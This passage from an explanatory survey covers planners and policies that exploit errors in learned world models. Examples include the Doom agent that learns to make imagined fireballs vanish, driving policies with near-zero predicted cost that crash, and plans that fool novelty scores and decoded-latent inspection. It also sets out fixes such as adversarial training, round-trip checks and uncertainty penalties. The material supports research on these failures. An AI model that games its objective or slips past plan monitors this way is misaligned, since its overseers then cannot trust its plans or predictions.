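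With the reset action available, agents learned to complete the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The failing agents kept their needs low but otherwise acted almost at random. In one setting, a penalty of 0.1 per reset restored success in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 left only 3 of 20 successful. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar collapse, from 20 successful runs out of 20 to 4, with rewards selected by an automated search. Its agents used the reset less often than they would have by acting at random, so they seem to have failed more because they didn't learn the task than because they learned to prefer the reset.

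These agents learned by trial and error, without a world model. A planner with an accurate model and a long enough horizon should predict that completing the task earns more than resetting alone. A planner with a horizon too short to reach the goal would find only the reset, and would depend on its critic to estimate the value of the better outcome beyond that horizon.

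## Experiments with planners that search a learned model before acting

An imperfect model almost always ranks some plans in the wrong order, but the theorems don't cover how often a planner's search will reach those plans. Researchers can measure this by having a planner choose a plan with its learned model, running the plan in a simulator, and comparing the result with the model's prediction. Planners in these tests have often chosen plans that reached the goal in the model's predictions but not in the simulator.

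### Early experiments

LeCun's group described the problem five years before his position paper. In *Model-Based Planning with Discrete and Continuous Actions*, Henaff, Whitney and LeCun (2017) trained a model on random moves in small grid mazes and planned by following its gradients. The model received each move as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen direction and a 0 for each of the others. Gradient search changes these numbers continuously, so it could produce blends of directions that correspond to no real move. The training data contained no blends. The model predicted far too high a reward for some of them, and the planner chose those.

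This planner solved 25.6% of 8 by 8 mazes. The researchers trained another model with random noise added to the moves, which smoothed its predictions for blends of pure moves. With that model, the success rate rose to 94.0% on 8 by 8 mazes and from 7.8% to 66.4% on 16 by 16 mazes. Henaff and colleagues compared the blends to adversarial examples.

In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) called planning "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". In one test, they trained a model on about half a million steps of a simulated three-valve chemical reactor running under its ordinary controllers. The planner then had to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour. Its cost function also penalized distance from a target pressure slightly below the level at which the plant must shut down. After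 10,000 steps of gradient search, the plan opened and closed the valves abruptly. The reactor's actual pressure went over the limit because the model predicted it wrongly, even though the cost function included pressure.

To fix this, they added a second network that learned to remove noise from recorded stretches of experience. It makes large corrections to stretches unlike its training data, so the planner can use the size of the correction as a penalty for unfamiliar plans. With the penalty, the reactor reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than under the hand-designed controllers.

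The results depended on the strength of the search. In a simulated running robot with six joints to control, gradient search without the penalty failed completely, while the cross-entropy method earned an average reward of 10,955. With the penalty, both searches earned nearly 13,000. Neither search exploited the model in balancing a pole on a cart, a task with only one action variable. Robots trained with the penalty learned to run within a few episodes but stopped improving after about ten, because the penalty also discouraged them from trying anything new.

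### The ball that passed through the cup

*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) compared planning with learned models to planning with the simulator. In one of the five tasks, the planner had to move a cup to catch a ball hanging from it on a string. The planner often tried to bring the ball in through the bottom of the cup.

The model had learned to predict the ball bouncing off the cup when given recorded actions, but during planning the search found actions for which the model predicted that the ball would pass through the cup. Testing the model only on recorded data would not have revealed this error. Lutter and colleagues suggest that planners exploit models most easily near abrupt changes such as collisions, where slightly different actions lead to very different outcomes.

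In the hardest task, a simulated humanoid had to stand up. The planner found actions that, according to the learned model, would make the humanoid float in mid-air, and it predicted more reward than it received at almost every moment. A planner that used the real simulator rarely overestimated its reward. In the other four tasks, the best learned models worked nearly as well as the simulator. Planning with a group of models instead of one doubled the reward in the ball-catching task, but it did not entirely prevent the planner from exploiting model errors.

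Prediction error was a poor guide to which models were safe to plan with. Training a model to predict more steps ahead kept reducing its error on recorded data, but the planner's reward began to fall when the model was trained to predict more than a few steps ahead. In the ball-and-cup task, the planner earned a high reward only with models that predicted in coarse time steps, although their error was about ten times that of models with finer steps.

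### The gap between model and simulator

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, which Rohun Agrawal and colleagues, including LeCun, first posted in December 2025, measures exploitation in the kind of latent world model that LeCun proposes. It uses DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features an existing vision network would compute from the next image. The model-simulator gap is

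Δ = L_env − L_model

where L_model is the distance to the goal that the model predicts for a plan, and L_env is the distance after the simulator has carried out the plan. A positive gap means that the plan looked better than it was.

On 50 maze problems, gradient search made the predicted distance small but hardly reduced the real distance, so the gap between them grew as the search continued. Agrawal and colleagues thought the search might be reaching states unlike the training data, or the predicted cost might vary too jaggedly with the actions for gradients to help much. They tried a remedy for each possibility.

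The first, online world modelling, runs the planner's own plans in the simulator and adds the results to the training data. The second, adversarial world modelling, looks for small changes to each recorded latent state and action that make the model's prediction as bad as possible, then trains the model to predict well despite them:

minimise over the model: max over δ of ‖pred(z_t + δ_z, a_t + δ_a) − z_t+1‖²

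Here δ_z and δ_a are the changes to the inputs, each limited to a fixed maximum size. The model is trained so that small changes in its inputs don't cause large changes in its predictions. This method needs no simulator and only one gradient step to find each pair of changes.

The table gives the percentage of 50 problems that the planners solved. All of them replanned after each step of the plan.

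| Task | Gradient search, original model | After online training | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Steer a ball through a maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Go through a door in a wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reach a point with a two-jointed arm | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

With adversarial training, gradient search matched or beat the cross-entropy method in about a tenth of the computing time. A lead of six percentage points is only three of the 50 problems, but the gains over the original model are mostly much larger. Adversarial training also narrowed the gap between the model and the simulator.

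Surprisingly, online training, which shows the model its own mistakes, did not narrow the gap and left the predicted cost as jagged as before. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that more data alone would not make gradient search reliable, but they tested only a single pass over at most 6,000 of the planner's own plans.

They also found that the cross-entropy method left almost no gap in the maze, and wrote that it "appears more robust to model error". Gradients can lead a search to a very narrow error in the model, whereas random sampling will usually find only errors that cover a wide range of plans. Many released world models use the cross-entropy method, so this result was reassuring.

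### When a longer search makes the plan worse

In November 2026, Tian and colleagues reported that the cross-entropy method can also exploit a world model. Earlier studies had usually counted how often an agent reached its goal with replanning, which can hide a bad plan if the next one repairs it. Tian and colleagues instead took the plan that a single search would have returned after each round and executed it in the simulator from the starting state.

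Their clearest case is Wall, a task in which an agent must go through a door between two rooms. They ran the released DINO-WM with its released planner on 148 problems. The plans solved 56% of them after 11 rounds of search, but only 39% after the full 30. Doubling the search to 60 rounds reduced this to 28%. The predicted cost kept falling throughout. In one example, the plan reached the goal after 10 rounds, but after 30 it left the agent on the wrong side of the wall, although the model still predicted success.

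They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal and it doesn't, and genuine if it does reach the goal. The adversarial rate of a planner is the share of problems solved by the plan from at least one round that the final plan fails:

adversarial rate = (problems solved and then lost) / (problems solved at any round)

On Wall, the search found a working plan for 122 problems and lost it again in 64, so the rate was 64/122, or 52%.

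To see why the search gave up good plans, they executed 50 candidates from the same round and compared predicted with actual costs. At round 10, when one candidate's predicted cost was 10 units lower than another's, its actual cost was about 8.5 units lower on average. At round 20, it was only 4.4 units lower. Early in a search, the candidates differ widely, and even a flawed model can separate most good ones from bad ones. Later the candidates are much alike, and the differences in their predicted costs come mostly from the model's error. In Smith and Winkler's calculations, the optimizer's curse likewise grows stronger as the options become more equal.

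The adversarial rate ranged from 0% to 68% across thirteen combinations of world model, task and search method. It was at least 14% in seven combinations and at most 8% in the other six. The test covered three released world models (DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and JEPA-WM) and a second search method, MPPI, which averages the candidates and gives more weight to those with lower cost function values. Each model and each search method had a rate of at least 14% in at least one combination.

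A low rate doesn't necessarily indicate exploitation. The search is credited with a success if any of its 30 plans works, so a plan that only just succeeds in one round may fail in the next by chance. Tian and colleagues checked which plans the search had preferred on Wall and on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. In all 82 cases where they could compare the two plans, the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the working plan it replaced, so the search was following predicted costs that ranked the plans wrongly.

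These results limit the earlier finding about the cross-entropy method but don't contradict it. Agrawal and colleagues measured the method's gap in the maze with DINO-WM, and Tian and colleagues found an adversarial rate of 0% for the same combination. The method is robust there, but not on Wall. Agrawal and colleagues reported 82% for Wall, but their agents could replan up to ten times, so that figure doesn't show how many single searches ended badly.

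Gradient search gives the same picture in a larger system. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, studied a three-level hierarchy of world models that steers a four-legged robot through a maze. From 720 saved situations, they executed the plan after 0, 10, 30 and 90 gradient steps. The actual distance to the current subgoal, in the units of the latent space, went from 25.3 to 23.0, then 22.8, then 23.4. The predicted distance fell throughout. They explain this by writing the predicted cost as the true cost minus the model's optimism, ε:

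C_pred = C_true − ε

A search step can lower C_pred by lowering the true cost or by raising the optimism. Once the easy improvements in true cost have run out, the search can lower C_pred further only by raising the optimism.

### Why limits and warning scores failed

Some adversarial plans on Wall used larger actions than any in the training data, so Tian and colleagues tried limiting every action to the range in that data. On Wall, this cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 37% and raised the success of the final plan from 39% to 52%. On Cube, where only 3% of the actions had been outside the range, it left the adversarial rate at 16% and slightly lowered success. Most of the bad plans consisted of ordinary actions in a combination that the model mispredicted, and a limit on single actions cannot exclude those.

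Another idea is to detect bad plans before carrying them out. Tian and colleagues tested scores that might separate plans that had turned adversarial from those that still worked. They measured how often each score ranked a randomly chosen adversarial plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one. The result is 1 if the score separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance.

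The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example, a standard measure of novelty, scored 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. The best of several other novelty measures scored 0.63 on Cube. Scores based on the size of the planned actions were at most 0.63 on Wall and 0.56 on Cube.

Scores based on the prediction fail because the search looks for actions whose predicted future resembles the goal image, which is an ordinary scene much like those in the training data. A bad plan therefore ends in the same predicted picture as a good one. On Wall, the predicted final states of all but one of the adversarial plans were as close to the training data as real images were. The coffee robot's model may likewise predict a normal view of a full mug on the table even when the plan would spill the coffee.

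This is a problem for the idea of inspecting an agent's plans by decoding its latent states. Someone inspecting these plans would have seen the agent reach its goal. Vendrov's proposal might still catch agents that plan to do something harmful, as intended, but it can't catch harm that the model doesn't predict.

Liu and colleagues found that a model was better at picking the best of several plans when the plans were made without its help than when a search had optimised them against it. In each of 300 situations in their maze, they executed eight plans from each of three sources. When the plans were recorded actions from the training data, the model picked the best of the eight 27% of the time, about twice as often as chance. When the plans came from a network that had learned to propose actions for a given goal, the figure was 22%. When they were the winners of eight long gradient searches,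 it was 12%, no better than chance.

They turned this into a method in which the separate network proposes plans and the world model only chooses among them. With 100 proposals and no gradient steps, the actual distance to the subgoal was 20.2, lower than gradient search achieved at any length they tested.

### A labelling error that the planner found

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the released training data. DINO-WM learns from both images and the agent's recorded position. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both rules, so it underestimated by half how far an action would change the agent's position. The adversarial plans exploited this error with actions that were too large.

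Nothing in ordinary testing revealed the mistake. The model's error on held-out data looked normal, because those data contained the same wrong positions.

To confirm the cause, Tian and colleagues corrected the positions with the simulator and trained the model a little further on them. The adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%, and the final plan's success rate rose from 39% to 82%. Reading the correct positions from the images worked about as well, with 85% success. The same amount of extra training on the original positions barely helped, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

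An error of this kind affects almost every action, so random sampling can find it as easily as gradients can. That may be why the cross-entropy method did so badly on Wall and so well in the maze. The 52% therefore partly reflects one faulty dataset. But *LeWorldModel*, which learns from images without recorded positions, still had rates of 16% on Cube and 47% with the two-jointed arm.

### The round-trip check

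Someone who knows about a labelling error can correct it, but Tian and colleagues also wanted a repair that works even when nobody knows what is wrong with the model. Their round-trip check tests whether a plan's actions are consistent with the states the model predicts for them.

A small network learns from the recorded data to infer the agent's action from two consecutive latent states. During planning, the same network infers actions from the predicted states. If a plan includes a big push to the right but the network infers a small one, the prediction is wrong.

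The world models in the test predict one state for every block of five actions, and many blocks lead to the same place. Two steps right and one up end where one up and two right do. The network therefore can't recover the separate actions, but for simple movements it can recover their sum. With g for the network, s(a_t) for the sum of the actions in block t, and H for the number of blocks, the mismatch of a plan is

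r(a) = (1/H) · Σ ‖g(ẑ_t, ẑ_t+1) − s(a_t)‖²

and the planner minimises

predicted cost + λ · r(a)

where λ sets how much the mismatch counts. Suppose plan A has a predicted cost of 2 and a mismatch of 3, while plan B has a predicted cost of 3 and a mismatch of 0.5. With λ = 1, their totals are 5 and 3.5, so the planner now prefers B. The check doesn't have to decide whether any single plan is bad. It only has to push bad plans down the ranking more often than good ones.

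The table shows the success of the final plan without replanning, in the order of the adversarial rate.

| World model | Task | Search | Adversarial rate | Success without check | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| *LeWorldModel* | Two-jointed arm | Cross-entropy | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
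| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| *LeWorldModel* | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| *LeWorldModel* | Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| *LeWorldModel* | T-shaped block | Cross-entropy | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| *LeWorldModel* | Two rooms | Cross-entropy | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| *LeWorldModel* | Two rooms | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
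| JEPA-WM | T-shaped block | Cross-entropy | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM | T-shaped block | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM | Maze | Cross-entropy | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

On the Wall task with DINO-WM and the cross-entropy method, the check raised the success rate from 0.39 to 0.76 and reduced the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. These results are close to those achieved with the corrected data, but the check doesn't require anyone to find the mistake. Stopping the search at its best round gave a success rate of 0.56. Penalising plans on which several models disagreed, an approach better known from policies trained in imagination, gave 0.61. The check added at most 3.1% to the planning time.

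The check gave no significant benefit where the adversarial rate was low, and in five of those six cases success went down. Tian and colleagues recommend measuring the rate first and not applying the check to planners where it is low. The check also did little for the two-jointed arm, where the effects of the actions don't simply add up, so their sum is the wrong thing to compare.

The check did not remove the danger of searching too long, either. When Tian and colleagues doubled the search on Wall to 60 rounds, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65. Any penalty becomes part of what the planner minimises, and a longer search has more chances to find plans that incur little penalty but still fail.

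A world model receives the action as an input, so its predicted states may contain information about the action whether or not the real world would respond that way. *ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one network to read actions from real pairs of states and another to read them from predicted pairs, then tested each on the other kind of pair. For some world models, the network trained on predicted pairs read actions from them easily but failed on real pairs. The round-trip check avoids the simplest form of this problem because its network learns from real states. Still, agreement between an action and its prediction is evidence only that the two are consistent, and the prediction can still be wrong.

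### What replanning recovers

With replanning, the cross-entropy method alone solved 54% of the Wall problems with its first plan and 88% after its second. Adding the check raised the total only to 89%. This small gain doesn't show that replanning makes the check unnecessary, because much of the protection came from a short search: the released settings for Wall with replanning stop each search after 10 rounds, just before the plans start to get worse.

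On Cube, the agent also had two plans, but replanning helped less, raising success from 64% to 70%. The check raised it further to 81%. If the robot arm drops the cube far from its target, the next plan starts from a worse position.

Replanning can even make exploitation of the learned model worse. Boney and colleagues point out that many planners save time by starting each new search from the previous solution. The planner then optimizes the same actions for longer than its settings suggest, which worsened the exploitation in their running robot.

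Mistakes in these tasks are also easy to undo. An agent on the wrong side of a wall can walk back, but the damage from exceeding the reactor's pressure limit would have been harder to reverse.

### Exploitation in a hierarchy

The hierarchical planning that LeCun proposes for long tasks gives a planner another model to exploit. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) adds a second level above *LeWorldModel*. The new level chooses among macro-actions, vectors that each represent a sequence of ordinary actions, and passes the predicted result to the original planner as a subgoal.

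For block-pushing goals 50 movements away, the original planner succeeded 52.7% of the time and the hierarchical planner only 38.7%. The subgoals were mostly at fault, since the lower level succeeded 73.3% of the time when the researchers gave it real intermediate states from a recording. When the upper level's search chose the macro-actions, its final predicted state matched the goal almost perfectly, but its first subgoal was a blurred scene that the block could not be in. The cost depended only on the final state, so it did not penalize unrealistic intermediate states.

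Caselli and colleagues then restricted the search to stay close to macro-actions from the training data. The success rate rose from 38.7% to 48.7%, and to 64.0% when the agent also kept to its first list of subgoals instead of revising it. For goals 75 movements away, the restricted search raised the success rate from 15.3% to 32.7%, but keeping to the first list made results worse.

Liu and colleagues saw something similar in their maze. In failed runs, 2.3% of the top level's subgoals were inside walls, compared with 0.9% in successful runs. An impossible subgoal can make a task fail even if the lower level plans perfectly.

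### Wrong plans for the right goal

In all of these experiments, the planner kept the goal its designers had given it. The agent on the wrong side of the wall had the correct goal image and was minimising its distance from that image, but it was wrong about how to reach the goal. The best evidence for this comes from the corrected position data, which changed only the model's predictions and eliminated most of the failures.

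The results, from small systems with ordinary budgets, support one part of Byrnes's argument, that a planner's search selects for errors that make a plan look better than it is. They don't show an agent seeking control or resisting correction, since these planners don't represent people who might intervene.

A lasting error in a model can still look like a goal to an observer, as with the coffee robot's fast turn in the wet kitchen. The robot's owners could tell the two apart by correcting the model and letting the robot plan again. If it still turned too fast, they would have to examine its cost function.

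Plans can also fail without exploitation. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) finds that planning fails when the goal lies beyond the end of the imagined sequence, even if every prediction is perfect. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a copy of *LeWorldModel* reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. The paper concludes that the planner's objective caused the drop, not its predictions.

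## Experiments with policies trained inside a learned model

A policy trained inside a world model can encounter the same model error repeatedly and learn to rely on it. To measure this, researchers train a policy on experience generated by the model and compare its score in the model with its score in the real environment.

### The fireballs that vanished

Ha and Schmidhuber ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *World Models* (2018), using the video game Doom. In the level they used, monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the agent has to dodge. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute of play. An average score of 750 counts as solving the level.

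The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play. An encoder compressed each image into 64 numbers, and a recurrent network, which keeps a running memory of what came before, learned to predict the next image's 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The policy had only 1,088 adjustable numbers. An evolutionary search tried many settings of these numbers inside the model and favoured those that kept the agent alive longest. The policy never played the real game during training.

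In early runs, the policy learned to move in ways that kept the imagined monsters from shooting at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the policy moved in a way that made it disappear. A player's movements don't have these effects in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the policy received the network's internal memory as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the inner workings of the game engine. The policy could therefore learn which movements changed that memory so that the network predicted no fireballs.

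To address this, they made the model more random. The network predicts a probability distribution over next latent states, and a setting called the temperature controls how much the sampled states vary. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and tested each policy in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
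| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210, and the best entry on the public leaderboard at the time scored 820. At the two lowest temperatures, the policy was almost perfect in the model but no better than random play in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, it scored higher in the real game than in the model.

Exploitation is only part of the explanation. At a temperature of 0.1, the model kept generating futures in which the monsters shot no fireballs, whatever the agent did, so the policy did not learn to dodge them. Raising the temperature brought the fireballs back.

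The extra randomness also made tricks unreliable. Suppose a certain movement makes an imagined fireball vanish 99% of the time and the agent faces 20 fireballs in a game. The trick works on all 20 in 82% of games. If extra randomness lowers the 99% to 80%, the trick works on all 20 in only 1% of games, and the policy does better by learning to dodge.

With too much randomness, the imagined game becomes too hard to learn from. At a temperature of 1.30, the average real score was lower than at 1.15, although the results varied much less from game to game. The score in the model fell steadily as the temperature rose, so Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by testing the policies in the real game.

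### A driving policy with a cost close to zero

Real trials are a poor way to discover such errors if each one can end in a crash. In *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (2019), Henaff, Canziani and LeCun therefore tried to train a driving policy entirely from recordings. They used 45 minutes of traffic-camera footage of a stretch of highway, which gave them the paths of 5,596 cars. Their world model learned to predict a car's surroundings from its acceleration and steering. The cost had one term for getting close to other cars and one for overlapping the lane markings. They trained the policy inside the model, using gradient descent to reduce the total predicted cost.

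The policies were tested in a simulator where every other car repeats its recorded path. A run succeeded if the car reached the end of the road without hitting anything or leaving the road. The policy that minimised predicted cost alone never succeeded. It travelled 11.9 metres on average, while a car that held its speed and direction travelled 87.3 metres and succeeded 16.2% of the time.

The recordings show people driving normally, so the training data didn't constrain the model's predictions for other situations. Some of these predictions happened to have a low cost, and the policy learned to steer towards those situations. Such errors persist when the set of recordings is fixed. An agent that kept gathering experience would correct them by visiting the states it had rated too favorably, but on a highway it would have to crash to do so.

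Henaff and colleagues added an uncertainty penalty, so that the policy minimised

Σ [ C(ŝ_t+i) + λ·U(ŝ_t+i) ], summed over the imagined steps i = 1, …, T

Here C is the original cost, U measures the model's uncertainty about a predicted state, and λ sets how much uncertainty counts. To compute U, they ran the model K times on the same input, each time with a different random selection of its internal units switched off (a technique called dropout), and added up the variances of the predicted numbers:

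U = Σ_j Var( f₁(s, a)_j, …, f_K(s, a)_j )

In a familiar situation, the K versions nearly agree, because training moved them all towards the same answer. For example, three of them might predict gaps of 9.8, 10 and 10.2 metres to the car ahead, with a variance of about 0.03. After a swerve that no driver in the recordings made, they might predict 4, 12 and 20 metres, with a variance of about 43. Penalising the policy for this variance discourages the swerve, even if the average prediction looks safe.

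One comparison shows the effect clearly:

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Uncertainty | 1,081.2 | 0.4 |
| Distance travelled | 14.9 m | 168.8 m |
| Success rate | 0% | 73.5% |

The policy with the lower predicted cost drove far worse. In the main results, adding the penalty raised the success rate from 0% to 69.1%, while the type of model and the two cost terms stayed the same. The failure must therefore have come from the policy exploiting the model, not from a badly chosen cost.

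The best version, which could predict several different futures, reached 74.8%. Human drivers in the recordings never collided, though the comparison is a little unfair because the other cars in the simulator do not move to avoid the policy's car.

### Short rollouts, penalties and cut-offs

Other researchers built similar protections into general methods. Many of these methods measure uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random settings. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a typical measure, the largest distance between any two members' predictions of the next state:

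d(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖ŝ′_i − ŝ′_j‖

As with dropout, the members agree where they have plenty of data, and each fills the gaps in its own way.

A different protection is to keep the imagined sequences, or rollouts, short. Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), the method introduced in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), starts every rollout from a state that the agent really visited:

s₀ from real data; a_t from the policy; ŝ_t+1 from the model; for t = 0, …, H − 1

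Each rollout stops after H steps, and the next begins from a different real state. The coffee robot might imagine five steps from the kitchen door, five from the hallway and five from beside the sofa, but never the whole errand. Errors can accumulate over only five steps, yet the policy is still trained on every stage of the task. A learned value function, which has the same role as LeCun's critic, estimates the future reward after the last imagined step.

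Even single-step rollouts helped markedly. MBPO's final performance rivalled that of the best model-free methods, and it learned much faster. The policy trains on both real and imagined steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that there are often 5 to 20 times as many imagined steps as real ones.

The safe length of a rollout depends on the model. Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024), in *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, put the reasonable maximum at around 15 to 20 steps for the type of model that early Dreamer agents used. They tried to look further ahead by adding a second, coarser model above the first, with policies at both levels. This approach did not beat ordinary methods, and they identified exploitation of the upper model as a central obstacle, much as Caselli and colleagues later found with planners. *Trust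 the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts rollouts to where the model seems reliable instead of using a fixed length.

In the driving study, by contrast, longer rollouts worked much better. Training penalized uncertainty at every step, so a long rollout could show that a slight drift now would lead to an unfamiliar situation later. The study also used no value function, so a short rollout would have left out everything after its last step.

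MBPO keeps collecting real experience as it trains. *MOPO* (2020) adapts the approach to a fixed dataset by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error, in practice from an ensemble. The method comes with a guarantee. Write J(π) for the real value of a policy π, J̃(π) for its penalised value in the model, and E(π) for the total penalty it collects there. If the penalties are large enough to cover the model's errors, the penalised value can't exceed the real one, and it can't fall short of it by more than 2E(π). For the policy π̂ with the highest penalised value, and any other policy π,

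J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) ≥ J(π) − 2E(π)

MOPO's guarantee is that if some good policy stays mostly in familiar situations, where it collects little penalty, the policy MOPO learns will be nearly as good or better. The guarantee does not cover good policies that lead through unfamiliar situations.

*MOReL* (2020) cuts the rollout off instead:

next state = HALT if d(s, a) is above a threshold; otherwise, the model's prediction

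HALT is an artificial state that the agent can never leave, and the agent receives a reward of −κ, a large negative number, for ending up there.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose the coffee robot predicts a reward of 5 for a careful turn and 10 for a fast turn across the wet floor, and its ensemble members differ by 0.1 on the careful turn and by 2 on the fast one. With λ = 1 and the disagreement as the penalty, MOPO scores the turns at 4.9 and 8, so it still chooses the fast one. MOReL with a threshold of 1 treats the fast turn as the end of the run, whatever its predicted reward. As with LeCun's guardrails, the designer has to choose between penalizing danger and forbidding it.

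Both methods rely on disagreement between ensemble members to reveal errors, but the members are all trained on the same data. If the data are wrong, the members can all make the same wrong prediction. This may be why penalising disagreement helped less than the round-trip check did on Tian and colleagues' Wall task.

### Failures at the edge of the data

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested the assumption behind penalties and cut-offs, that policies trained from a fixed dataset fail because of the model's errors. Training still failed when the true dynamics replaced the learned model and every imagined step was correct.

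The cause lies in how the value function learns. For each imagined step from state s to state s′, training moves the estimate for s towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for s′:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ·Q(s′, a′)

The estimate for s′ also needs correcting, which happens only if some rollout includes an action taken from s′. The agent reaches some states only on the last imagined step of a rollout and never acts from them, so their estimates stay at their initial values.

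Suppose the coffee robot's rollouts last two steps, and the balcony door, which appears in no recording, is two steps from the nearest recorded position. The door's true value is 0, but the network happens to assign it 50. With γ = 0.9 and no other rewards, training sets the value of the state before the door to 45 and the one before that to 40.5. The robot learns to go to the door, even though its world model is perfect and its reward is exactly what the designers wanted. An observer could easily conclude that somebody had given it that goal.

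The problem arises only if such states exist and training samples them. Longer rollouts would let the agent act from more of these states, but the learned model's errors would also accumulate over more steps.

As the model improves, the members of an ensemble come to agree and MOPO's penalty shrinks. With a perfect model the penalty disappears, but the false value of the balcony door remains. MOPO's guarantee that a perfect model yields the best possible policy assumes that training finds the policy with the highest value in the model, which short rollouts with a faulty value function may not do. Some of the benefit of uncertainty penalties may therefore have come from keeping policies away from the edge.

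The older explanation fits the Doom and driving results, because those policies had no value function and optimised the total over each imagined sequence. LeCun's critic, in its basic form, learns from recorded intrinsic costs instead of its own estimates, which rules out the loop that spread the false value back from the door. But it has no training target for a state after which the memory records nothing, so its estimate there is also a guess.

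### Video models as practice grounds for robots

In 2026, several groups trained robot policies inside large video generators. The policies were mostly vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. They usually learn by imitating human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can improve them further, but on a physical robot this takes many attempts, and someone has to reset the scene after each one. A video model that responds to the robot's actions can simulate the attempts instead.

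Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, found that these models tend to predict success even when the gripper misses the object, because they are usually trained on human demonstrations, which mostly show success. The researchers instead let a robot play without supervision for up to eight hours at a time. One AI model proposed tasks based on what was on the table, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, and a second one attempted them. The resulting 30 hours of recordings included many slips, collisions and missed grasps.

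To test the video model, 18 policies of varying quality ran both in the model and on the real robot, and their success rates in the two settings had a correlation of 0.88. Policies that had learned from at most ten demonstrations then trained further inside the model, and their success rates on the real robot improved by up to 65%.

Training in a comparison model, which had learned from six hours of human demonstrations, helped less and became unstable. The policy began to exploit failures that the model mistook for successes, and it succeeded less often on the real robot. Yin and colleagues report that long training can have this effect more generally. A small error in predicted depth or contact changes which movements count as successes, and the policy gradually specialises in movements that succeed only in the model. They recommend using real trials to decide when to stop training early,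 or keeping the policy close to its starting point.

However, some policies that had learned nonsensical movements to exploit the model still worked well on the real robot. Yin and colleagues suggest that the situations that triggered these movements never came up in reality. As in Doom, randomness in the model's predictions made the policies more robust.

### Updating the model as the policy changes

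As a policy improves, it starts to behave differently from the one that supplied the training data, so a fixed model becomes less reliable just as the policy begins to depend on it. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) updates the model during training. It first trains the model on 1,500 recordings of the original policy and improves the policy inside it. It then records 1,000 attempts by the improved policy, uses them to refine the model, and continues training.

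They also start some of the rollouts just before the point where the policy tends to fail, for example as the gripper closes on a banana. A rollout from the beginning of the task would have to predict the whole approach first, and the accumulated errors might lead the model to predict a grasp where the real gripper would miss. MBPO starts short rollouts from real states for the same reason.

The table gives average success rates in percent. WMPO is an earlier method that trains its video model once and then uses it as a simulator. The simulated tasks come from LIBERO, a standard set of tasks, with one demonstration per task. The researchers tested three tasks on each of the two physical arms, with 30 trials per task.

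| Setting | Original policy | After WMPO | After *WoVR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks | 40.5 | 50.9 | 69.5 |
| Franka arm | 51.1 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| Piper arm | 15.5 | 18.9 | 28.9 |

Reinforcement learning directly in the LIBERO simulator, with the same budget of 2,500 attempts, reached only 44.6%. So practice in an imperfect model can improve a policy more than a small amount of practice in the environment itself. The gains were smaller on the Piper, which has noisier sensing and control.

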